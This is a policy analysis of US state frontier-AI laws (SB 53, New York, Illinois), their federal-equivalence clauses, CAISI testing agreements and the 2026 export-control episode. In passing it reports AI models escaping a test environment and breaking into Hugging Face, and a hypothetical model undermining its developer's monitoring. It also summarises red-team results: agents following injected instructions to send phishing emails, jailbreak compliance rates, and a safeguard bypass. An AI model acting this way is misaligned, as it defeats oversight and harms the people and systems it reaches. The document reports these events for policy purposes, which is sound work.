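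Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed their own case that month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents involving AI agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The groups could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

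So the main legal response to the year's best-known AI safety incident relies on laws written long before frontier models existed. Critics of SB 53 can fairly say that it has added little so far, while its supporters conclude that California should have passed something stronger. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and Encode's Nathan Calvin says the bill would have required audits and more precautions against losing control of a model. Audits might have exposed the weak test environment.

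LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office, which is some evidence for deference. But California could benefit from EU reporting without giving up its own powers by requiring developers to send it a copy of any incident report they file with the office.

### Voters outside California

Some of California's own members of Congress agree that one state should not set rules for the whole country. Eight of them opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and one, Ro Khanna, said after the hack that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level".

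One reply is that California is regulating companies that do much of their work there. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and Bonta is suing over how the company ran its own tests. If a factory in California leaked poison into a river that flowed through Nevada, few people would say that California had to wait for Congress before inspecting it.

The strength of the democratic objection also depends on what the rule requires. When California makes a developer publish a safety framework, Texans can read it too and lose almost nothing. If California ordered the developer to shut down a model, Texans might also lose access to it and would have a much stronger objection.

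Defenders of state laws add that Congress can override any state safety law with one clear clause. This is only partly reassuring, because Congress finds it hard to pass anything and a bad state rule could last for years. But a bad federal ceiling would also be hard to change, and people under a weak one could turn only to Congress, whereas Californians who dislike SB 53 can also go to their legislature. That is a fairly strong reason to avoid a ceiling when nobody is sure what the right rules are.

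### A federal floor

One current proposal would set a federal floor and leave California free to go further. In her November summary of the revised FRONTIER Act, Representative Trahan called for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reports. The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The July version made no exception for stricter state rules.

Developers would gain less from a floor than from a ceiling. Under a floor, they could stop complying with weaker state rules, but they would still have to follow stricter ones, and states could keep adding more.

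It is also not always obvious which law is more protective. Suppose Congress required companies to report every escape from a test environment within 72 hours. California's law covers fewer incidents and ordinarily allows 15 days, but it requires a report within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. If a court had to choose between the two laws as a whole, it would probably choose the federal one, and the 24-hour rule would no longer apply. If it compared them duty by duty, companies would have to report escapes within 72 hours and emergencies within 24. That would be safer, but companies would have two sets of rules to follow.

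Congress would also have to decide who compares the state and federal rules. If it chose the Commerce Department, an administration hostile to state laws could get rid of them by finding each one less protective than the federal rule. Courts would be slower but harder for an administration to control. Congress could make the courts' task easier by telling them to compare individual duties and to uphold the state's version unless a company shows that the federal one is at least as strict.

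## How state laws already accept equivalent federal rules

If Congress set a federal floor, someone would have to compare each state rule with the federal one to see which was more protective. The three state laws already provide for a similar comparison. A state agency compares the rules, and if the federal rule is good enough, developers may follow it instead of the state's. These equivalence clauses give federal rules some deference, but less than OpenAI asked for in 2025.

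### California's clause step by step

SB 53's clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, which deals with reports of critical safety incidents. In the text that the California Legislature passed, it works like this:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
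2. A developer that wants to follow the federal document instead of California's reporting rules declares this to the office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the reporting section, but only to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard.
4. A developer that falls short of the federal standard violates California law.
5. If the federal document no longer meets the conditions in step 1, the office must revoke the designation.

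The office can decline to designate a document even if it meets every condition, and developers do not have to use designated documents. A general federal rule on reporting hacks would probably not qualify, even with a very short deadline, because it would not be intended to address catastrophic risk.

The list includes guidance documents, even though federal guidance is not normally binding. Once a developer declares that it will follow designated guidance, breaching that guidance violates SB 53. A federal agency with no power to fine anyone could therefore write a reporting standard that California's attorney general could enforce against every large developer that had opted in.

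The clause could also leave California unaware of some incidents, because the federal document does not have to require reports to the state. A company that opted in could report only to the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services might then never learn of the incident, and its yearly anonymised summary would omit it, since the summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed. The attorney general would also struggle to find out that a company had missed a federal deadline. SB 53 lets California forward incident reports to the federal government, but the state cannot require a federal agency to share the reports it receives.

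### A 10-day federal deadline and a 30-day one

Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance asking developers to report the same incidents that SB 53 covers, within 10 days in ordinary cases and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. California's limits are 15 days and 24 hours. The office can designate the guidance, and a large developer can then declare that it will follow it.

The developer later discovers an ordinary incident and reports it to the federal agency on day 20. The guidance is voluntary, so the agency can do nothing about the delay. California's attorney general can sue, because the developer failed to meet the standard it had opted into. The penalty, up to $1 million, would depend on how serious the violation was. SB 53 penalises only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum would be less than 0.2% of the company's revenue the year before.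 A smaller frontier developer that did the same thing would also break the law but face no civil penalty.

(SB 53's list of punishable conduct does not mention federal standards. The attorney general would have to sue the company for failing to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires. That is probably the right reading, since the clause is part of that section.)

A report on day 12 would also be a violation, although a competitor that had not opted in could legally have reported to California on day 15. Few companies would accept a shorter deadline just to send the report to a different agency. Opting in makes sense mainly for a company that has to meet the federal deadline anyway and wants to skip the California filing.

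SB 53 sets no notice period for leaving the arrangement. A developer that realised on day 9 that it would miss the federal deadline could apparently withdraw its declaration and report to California by day 15. The office may be able to prevent this by writing a notice period into its regulation.

If the federal guidance instead allowed 30 days, twice California's limit, the office could not reasonably call it equivalent, and the developer could not opt in. If the developer then reported to both governments on day 20, it would meet the federal deadline but miss California's by five days, and it would face the same maximum penalty there.

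### How far the clause is from OpenAI's request

Even a perfect federal rule on incident reports would leave most of SB 53 in place, including its duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internally used models and whistleblowers, and its ban on misleading statements.

The clause covers only federal documents, so California could not designate the EU Code of Practice, however strict it was. International standards have a smaller role elsewhere in the act. A developer's framework must explain how it incorporates them, and the state's Department of Technology must consider international thresholds in its annual recommendations for changing the law's definitions, which start by January 1, 2027. The department must go further with federal definitions and align its recommendations with them as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, though only the legislature can change the law.

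A CAISI testing agreement would not qualify either, because an agreement with one company is not a law, a regulation or, on any ordinary reading, a guidance document.

| | OpenAI's 2025 letter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Sign | Declare its intent, then meet the federal standard |
| Which outside frameworks count | The European code and similar frameworks, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | Federal laws, regulations and guidance documents |
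| State duties replaced | All of them | Incident reporting |
| Who checks that the outside framework is as strict | Nobody named | Office of Emergency Services |
| If the developer breaks the outside commitment | Not addressed | It violates state law |
| If the outside framework becomes weaker | Not addressed | The office must revoke the designation |

The two approaches have little in common except the idea that one set of paperwork might satisfy two governments. Another provision of SB 53 may do more to make that possible in practice. It lets a company publish the contents of its transparency report inside a larger document, such as the system card that developers commonly release with a new model. A company already writing a safety document for someone else can add whatever California requires and publish once. California gives up no power by allowing this, and no official has to decide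 whether two laws are equivalent.

### When California added the clause

The bill included the clause by September 5, 2025, twenty-five days after Lehane wrote to Newsom. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that day's text, lists the power to designate federal documents among the bill's provisions.

The clause that puts the Office of Emergency Services in charge of the alternative most likely first appeared in one of the bill's September versions. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a page tracking the bill, shows amended texts on July 17, September 2 and September 5. Under the July text, incident reports went to the attorney general.

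The dates suggest that the clause could be a partial concession to OpenAI, but it could also be ordinary drafting. The committee's analysis lists many changes made since July to meet opponents' concerns, including the lower penalties and the removal of the audit, but the clause is not among them. It is also not obvious that the clause won anyone over. The analysis still lists two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill, though it notes that some organisations may not have had time to update their positions.

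### New York and Illinois

New York copied California's clause and fixed one of its weaknesses. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer that follows a designated federal standard must send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. New York therefore loses no information by deferring, and the developer only has to add a recipient.

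The New York clause is also narrow. It replaces only the duty to report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Companies must still provide the summaries of risks from internally used models that the same section requires. The new state office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, such as information about what happened after an incident, according to the amended act published by the New York State Senate. A company that had opted in to a federal rule would probably have to meet those too.

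Illinois sets much stricter conditions for accepting a federal document than California and New York do, but gives developers much more in return. The document must match the state's incident reporting rules, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least about as strict as the state's own. A developer that meets such a standard counts as complying with "this Act", while the California and New York provisions refer only to their reporting rules.

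| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who decides | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, after consulting the attorney general |
| Duty to accept a qualifying federal document | No | No | Yes |
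| What the document must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and audits |
| What it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Possibly the whole act |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the Illinois clause broader than the other two. It is certainly harder to satisfy, but it is unclear how much of the act a federal standard would replace. For example, whistleblower protection is not among the conditions, so a federal document could qualify without it. A company that met the federal standard might then argue that it had complied with the entire act, including the whistleblower section and the duty to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee.

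The act treats a company as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, which suggests a narrower reading in which each federal duty replaces only its state counterpart. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, refers to federal rules satisfying "corresponding requirements", which implies a similar reading. The narrower reading seems more sensible, since legislators probably did not intend a federal audit rule to cancel protections for employees. Even on the broad reading, employees would keep some protection, because Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to cover people who report violations of the AI law.

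The 10-day federal guidance in the earlier example would have helped the developer only in California, because New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours. A federal document would need a 72-hour deadline to replace all three filings, and Illinois would still require audits.

None of the three laws accepts a report made to either of the other two states, although they define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a separate bill with the liability shield that OpenAI backed for a time, would however have treated compliance with another state's substantially similar safety law as compliance with Illinois's.

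Of these legislatures' bills, SB 3444 also came closest to Lehane's proposal, and it filled in some details he had left out. The federal agreement had to give an agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. The developer had to certify to the attorney general that its agreement qualified. But a developer with a safety protocol could get the bill's protection by making an agreement, whatever the evaluations found. The whole Illinois act would also have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements", even if those were weaker than the state's.

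### What a state could accept now

By December 2026, the clauses had had little chance to apply. Only California's was in force, and neither the federal testing agreements nor the early-access scheme sets a standard for reporting incidents. Illinois's clause will take even longer to apply, because Congress has not required any frontier developer to hire an outside auditor.

The clauses would not have mattered much under the main federal bills either. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might well meet all three states' tests, since it has a 72-hour deadline, covers dangerous deception by models and requires yearly audits. But it would also override the states' reporting rules, leaving no state duty that compliance with the federal rule could satisfy. The clauses are useful mainly when federal rules don't preempt state law.

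A federal agency could issue an equivalent standard without waiting for Congress. If CAISI, for example, published guidance covering the same incidents as the state laws, with reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 24 hours, California and New York could both designate it. Developers that opted in would report to CAISI and send New York a copy, and the two states' attorneys general could penalise large developers for late reports. That would give the country something close to a uniform reporting system. The system would depend on the state laws surviving, which may be why an administration that wants to override them has not tried this approach.

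### Who decides what is equivalent

None of the laws defines "substantially equivalent". *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, described California's test as whether the federal rules are "as strict as California standards". The statute is slightly more lenient. A federal deadline of 16 days would presumably pass and one of 30 days would presumably fail, but it is unclear whether 15 business days, about three weeks, would pass.

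Deadlines are easy to compare, but the comparison must include when the clock starts. In New York and Illinois, it starts no later than when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A federal rule might also allow 72 hours but start the clock only when the developer confirms the incident. A company that took a month to investigate could then report a month later under the federal rule.

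A federal rule can also be stricter in one way and weaker in another. Suppose it has a 10-day reporting deadline but leaves out dangerous deception by a model, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act did. It is unclear under California's clause whether a faster report makes up for a missing category. If the office designated the rule, a company that kept quiet about a deceptive model could claim it had met the federal standard. California could reply that the company complied only "to the extent" of the incidents the federal rule covered, but a court might have to decide. The office would do better to designate only documents that cover every kind of incident in SB 53.

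Stricter federal guidance could make California's law stronger. Such guidance might require companies to report every escape from a test environment, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, which state officials decided OpenAI did not have to report. That would be stricter than SB 53, and the office could designate it. A company that opted in and then hid a harmless escape would be breaking California law, even though SB 53 itself does not require such reports.

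Three agencies will make these judgements separately, and they may disagree about the same document. Financial regulators have made similar decisions about foreign rules for years, with mixed results. A developer whose preferred document was turned down would have little chance in court in California or New York, where by law the office "may" designate one, but a better case in Illinois, where the agency "shall" designate documents that qualify.

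### When the federal standard changes

An equivalence clause ties part of a state's law to a document that others can change. Suppose California designates the 10-day guidance, and a year later the federal agency extends the deadline to 30 days. The Office of Emergency Services must then revoke its designation, but repealing a regulation in California ordinarily involves public notice and a comment period. Until the office revokes the designation, a developer that reports on day 20 can say it has met the designated document's standard.

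The office could avoid this by designating a specific, dated version of the guidance. A developer that had opted in would then still owe a report within 10 days, even if the federal government later changed or withdrew the guidance. By that point, the 10-day deadline might exist only in a California regulation, but the developer could withdraw its declaration and return to California's 15-day deadline.

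Tying a state law to a dated version of federal guidance would not protect the state against a change of interpretation. A federal agency might announce that it does not consider a certain kind of model failure an incident. The wording of the guidance would stay the same, so state officials might not notice the change. If California later sued a company for failing to report such a failure, the company would cite the announcement, and a judge might well give weight to the agency's reading of its own document. New York would be more likely to notice the problem because it would receive fewer reports.

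Some federal standards for frontier AI would be very easy to change. The June 2026 executive order on early access to models did not set the amount of computing power above which a model is covered, and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, as Crowell & Moring noted. A state that automatically adopted each change to the federal definition would let the head of an intelligence agency decide which companies its safety law covered. SB 53 avoids this because the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature adopt a federal definition.

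The Illinois clause has a drafting problem because it mentions only one way for a developer to lose its protection, which is withdrawing its declaration. In California and New York, a developer also loses protection when the state revokes the designation. If a federal rule became weaker and the Illinois agency removed it from its website, a developer could argue that its earlier declaration still protected it. The better reading is probably that a removed document is no longer "designated", but a few more words in the statute would have settled the point. One advantage of the Illinois approach is that changing a website is usually quicker than repealing a regulation.

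### The exemption for federal contracts

Like the July draft, SB 53 also excuses a developer from any duty that "strictly conflicts" with the developer's contract with a federal body. This exemption does not involve any test of equivalence. Five developers had agreements with CAISI by mid-2026, so the exemption could matter a good deal if those agreements count as contracts.

SB 53 does not define "contract," and whether a document counts as one depends on what it says. A document in which each side makes binding promises probably does. One that records what the two sides hope to do, and that either can abandon at any time, may not.

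Even a binding agreement would have to conflict "strictly" with the law, which suggests that it counts only if the company cannot obey both. An agreement that only overlaps with the law would not be enough, because a developer can let federal staff test its model's cyberattack abilities and also publish a framework for California.

Secrecy terms are the most likely source of conflict, and SB 53 already deals with most of them. Suppose an agreement forbids a company from revealing the results of a classified biology test. SB 53 requires the company to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its transparency report, but the company can redact whatever it must to protect national security or comply with federal law, as long as it explains the redaction as far as it safely can. It can therefore comply with both the agreement and SB 53.

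Incident reports are harder, because the right to redact covers documents that a company publishes, and these reports go privately to the state. A model might undermine its developer's monitoring during a classified federal project whose contract forbids the company to tell anyone outside the federal government. SB 53 would require a report within 15 days if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the exemption would probably apply, so the company would not have to file it. The company would still have to meet its other duties, so this exemption could never give a CAISI agreement the effect Lehane wanted.

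A federal agency and a developer could, however, create a conflict deliberately. The exemption also covers contracts made after SB 53 and secrets that don't matter to national security. If a testing agreement required the company to keep all safety incidents confidential, the company could claim that it no longer had to report them to California. A judge might refuse to honour a term whose only purpose was to escape state law, but SB 53 gives no express ground for refusing. The company would not have to tell the state that it was relying on the exemption. California could fix much of this by limiting the exemption to classified information and requiring developers to give notice when they use it.

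New York and Illinois left the exemption out of their AI laws. All three states exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, but that exclusion does not let a company withhold a report because it promised a federal agency confidentiality. A developer whose promise conflicts with New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have to persuade a court that federal law overrides state law, and a voluntary testing agreement is a weak basis for that argument.

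## What a federal testing agreement covers and leaves out

Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, a testing agreement with CAISI would have counted as compliance with all of SB 53. That would be fair only if the agreement protected the public about as well as the law does. CAISI's agreements let federal experts examine a model before the public can use it, which no state can do, but they do little of what the state laws do.

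### Who has signed and what CAISI tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, announced the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

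Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. An ordinary version might refuse to help with a nerve agent, so testing it would mostly measure how well it refuses. Testing the modified version shows what someone could get from the model after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased models.

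NIST says these tests cover "national security-related capabilities and risks" but does not list them. They probably include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In October 2026, for example, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the center, by then renamed CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Neither NIST announcement mentions models escaping their developers' control, which the state laws treat as a catastrophic risk, but the center may test for that anyway.

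### Withdrawal and bad results

NIST announced the agreements without publishing their texts, so it is hard to tell how binding they are. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the original memoranda as not legally binding. If so, either side could presumably have withdrawn at any time. The renegotiated versions might be stricter.

A non-binding agreement probably does not count as a "contract" under SB 53's exemption for conflicts with federal contracts. That helps California, because a company could not easily cite a confidentiality term in its agreement to withhold an incident report. But the agreement's non-binding status is also a reason not to accept it in place of the law, because the state would be replacing a legal duty with a promise the company could drop.

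NIST also mentions no consequence for a bad result. In 2024 it referred to giving companies feedback, and in 2026 to "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it could tell the developer, who could then fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead anyway. The agreement, as NIST describes it, does not let CAISI fine the developer or stop the release.

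State law could matter more at that point. If the developer's published framework promises certain safeguards for a model that dangerous, releasing the model without them would violate SB 53. But California's attorney general would first have to find out about the result, and CAISI has no duty to tell the state.

### What CAISI publishes

CAISI's best-known public evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one set of tests, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment containing malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details. In another set, when evaluators used a common jailbreak (a way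 of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

No state agency produces anything like CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Developers are also unlikely to compare their models so directly with competitors' models in their own transparency reports. But the evaluation is little evidence of whether the testing agreements work. DeepSeek had not signed one, and CAISI did not need its permission, because anyone can download the models.

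The agreements do not guarantee publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI resume publishing, partly because CAISI had publicly shown how Chinese models compare with American ones (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

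The pause was either short or incomplete. NIST has since listed assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. Anyone can download these models, too. A better test of CAISI's independence would be a report that embarrassed an American company it had an agreement with.

### The agreements against the state duties

| State duty | Does a CAISI agreement cover it? | Reason |
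|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | Absent | NIST describes testing and research, but no published safety commitments |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Partly covered | CAISI may learn more than the report would contain, but the public may learn nothing |
| Tell the state about risks from internally used models | Partly covered | CAISI has tested unreleased models, but NIST gives no schedule for doing so |
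| Report critical safety incidents by a deadline | Absent from NIST's descriptions; text not public | NIST mentions sharing information, but no list of incidents and no deadline |
| Protect whistleblowers | Absent | NIST mentions no protection for employees |
| Hire an outside auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | Absent | CAISI tests models; an auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises |
| Pay a penalty for a violation | Absent | The 2024 memoranda were not binding, and NIST mentions no penalties in the later agreements |

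Some of these entries, especially the one on incident reports, could change if the unpublished texts were released. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If that agreement required OpenAI to tell CAISI promptly, the federal government had a better reporting rule than California, whose officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

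Some companies have also promised more than the agreements appear to require. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. That would cover some events that SB 53 leaves out. But the promise comes from one company, has no deadline, and does not clearly cover a model that deceives its own developer.

The table leaves out two advantages CAISI has over the states. The bigger one is that CAISI can find a danger while the developer still has time to fix it. A state usually learns about a danger from a document the developer publishes on release day, or from an incident report sent after something has gone wrong. CAISI's testers can also draw on classified knowledge. For example, a biologist who knows where amateurs usually fail when making a pathogen can check whether a model helps with that step, without publishing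 a guide to it. California's attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and some technologists, but they will not be able to run that kind of check.

Federal testing and state law are more useful together than apart. If a developer promised in its frontier AI framework to give CAISI access before every major release, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise or publicly change the framework and explain why. California could thus make a voluntary federal test harder to skip, without running any tests itself. If California had accepted the agreement as a substitute for SB 53, the developer could have skipped the test without breaking any state law.

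### How secure CAISI is

CAISI's work depends on decisions by the president and the Commerce Secretary, because Congress has not passed a law establishing it. The Biden administration created its predecessor after a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The organization continued under a new name and with new priorities. A future secretary could presumably change those priorities again, or close the center, without congressional approval.

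CAISI's position can change quickly, as events in 2026 showed. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. The order to stop publishing came in June.

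CAISI's funding and staffing are harder to assess because neither of NIST's announcements gives a budget or headcount. More than 40 evaluations suggest real capacity, but the total does not show how thorough they were, since a quick check of one capability might count the same as a month of work on a new model. OpenAI's plan to make CAISI evaluations mandatory for the most capable models would require a larger and more permanent body, as would any plan for states to rely on CAISI instead of their own rules.

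On November 24, CAISI asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Better methods would also help state officials and auditors, who will have to judge whether a developer's own tests were sound.

### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the administration began working on a way to examine such models before their release. Trump signed the resulting Executive Order 14409 on June 2 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

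Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up an early-access scheme. It has four main steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.
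4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licensing system. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers stay out or if officials define the covered models too narrowly.

The scheme covers a narrower range of risks than the state laws do. Models qualify based on their hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. CAISI also has a smaller role than its agreements might suggest. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and requires them to consult officials including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST.

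The administration then narrowed the scheme further. Axios reported in August that it covered only closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A large company that released a frontier model's weights would therefore fall under the state laws but outside the federal scheme. This gap is serious because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

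Axios found in September that the scheme also had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. The company had released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 it received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

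The government has not published the directive or explained its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done this for sales of chip technology to China. It had never before used this power to cut off every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

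Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the letter. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some of its competitors', and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

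The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government more access to its models before release. In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and dealing with security risks.

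The government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 raises doubts about how much a federal test is worth to a developer or a state. The government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also says that CAISI examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that another part had found inadequate. However, most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the risk was small, and the government may have known something it did not share.

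OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The administration approved a full release on July 8. Axios reported that both companies disliked this case-by-case approach and wanted a written process.

### A secret scheme

The administration finished the early-access scheme in August but told companies it would not publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Even the companies that helped shape the scheme were relying largely on memory for its contents. Semafor reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

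Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) thought they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined in November to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with the group.

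There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified. Developers who saw the questions in advance could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers who saw them could learn which capabilities worry the government most. These reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the length of a review or the procedure for challenging a decision. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a rough threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

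The secrecy also stops the scheme from working with the states' equivalence clauses, because state officials cannot compare their rules with a document they have not seen.

### Stronger and less predictable

Federal oversight became much stronger in 2026, at least in its power to stop a model. No state can order a developer to withdraw a model within hours. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported the government's first order to an AI company to restrict access to one of its models, and predicted that such interventions would become more common. It said the government might one day use similar powers against other hazards, such as fully automated AI research.

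The same events made federal oversight less predictable. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but he worries that without public rules or court review, a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) adds that nobody outside the process can be sure which models the scheme covers, or whether developers may still share them with foreign governments.

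Conner is a political opponent of the administration, but his criticism is more credible because people who usually disagree with him about regulation have similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the approach looked more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's.

The new federal power is also the wrong kind for a state to defer to. Export controls restrict who may have access to a technology. They do not require a developer to publish its safety plans or report dangerous incidents, and they do not stop it from firing whistleblowers. They also do not give developers the certainty that supporters of a single federal standard promise. In June 2026 a company could read SB 53 to learn what California required, but it could not tell what would lead the Commerce Department to block its next model.

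Defenders of such broad discretion usually argue that rulemaking is too slow for emergencies. That justifies a power to act first and explain soon afterwards, like the temporary suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act, but not keeping the reasons secret after the emergency has passed.

### What evidence would settle equivalence

Even with classified passages removed, the texts of the agreements and the early-access scheme would show which models the government examines, whether companies must report incidents, what companies must keep confidential and how either side can withdraw. A state official could then quickly fill in the uncertain entries in the table above.

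CAISI could publish anonymised results from its evaluations of American models, including how often it found a serious problem and what the developer did next. These results would help show whether the system works, which the texts of the agreements alone would not. The lack of a formal penalty would matter much more if developers often released models with serious problems unchanged than if they nearly always fixed or delayed them. Results from cases where a developer disagreed with CAISI would be especially useful, since a voluntary system works easily with companies that were going to cooperate anyway.

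The Hugging Face break-in is another test of whether federal reports should replace state ones. The federal government could disclose when OpenAI told it about the incident, how much OpenAI revealed and what officials did in response. California's attorney general could compare that with what the state learned and when. If the federal government heard earlier and acted, that would be a strong argument for the change, provided that California received copies of the federal reports.

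Incident reporting seems to be the SB 53 duty closest to having a federal equivalent. NIST has announced a document on "incident readiness and response" during the training and evaluation of advanced models. If that document, or a later version, specified which incidents developers should report and how quickly, California could consider designating it under SB 53.

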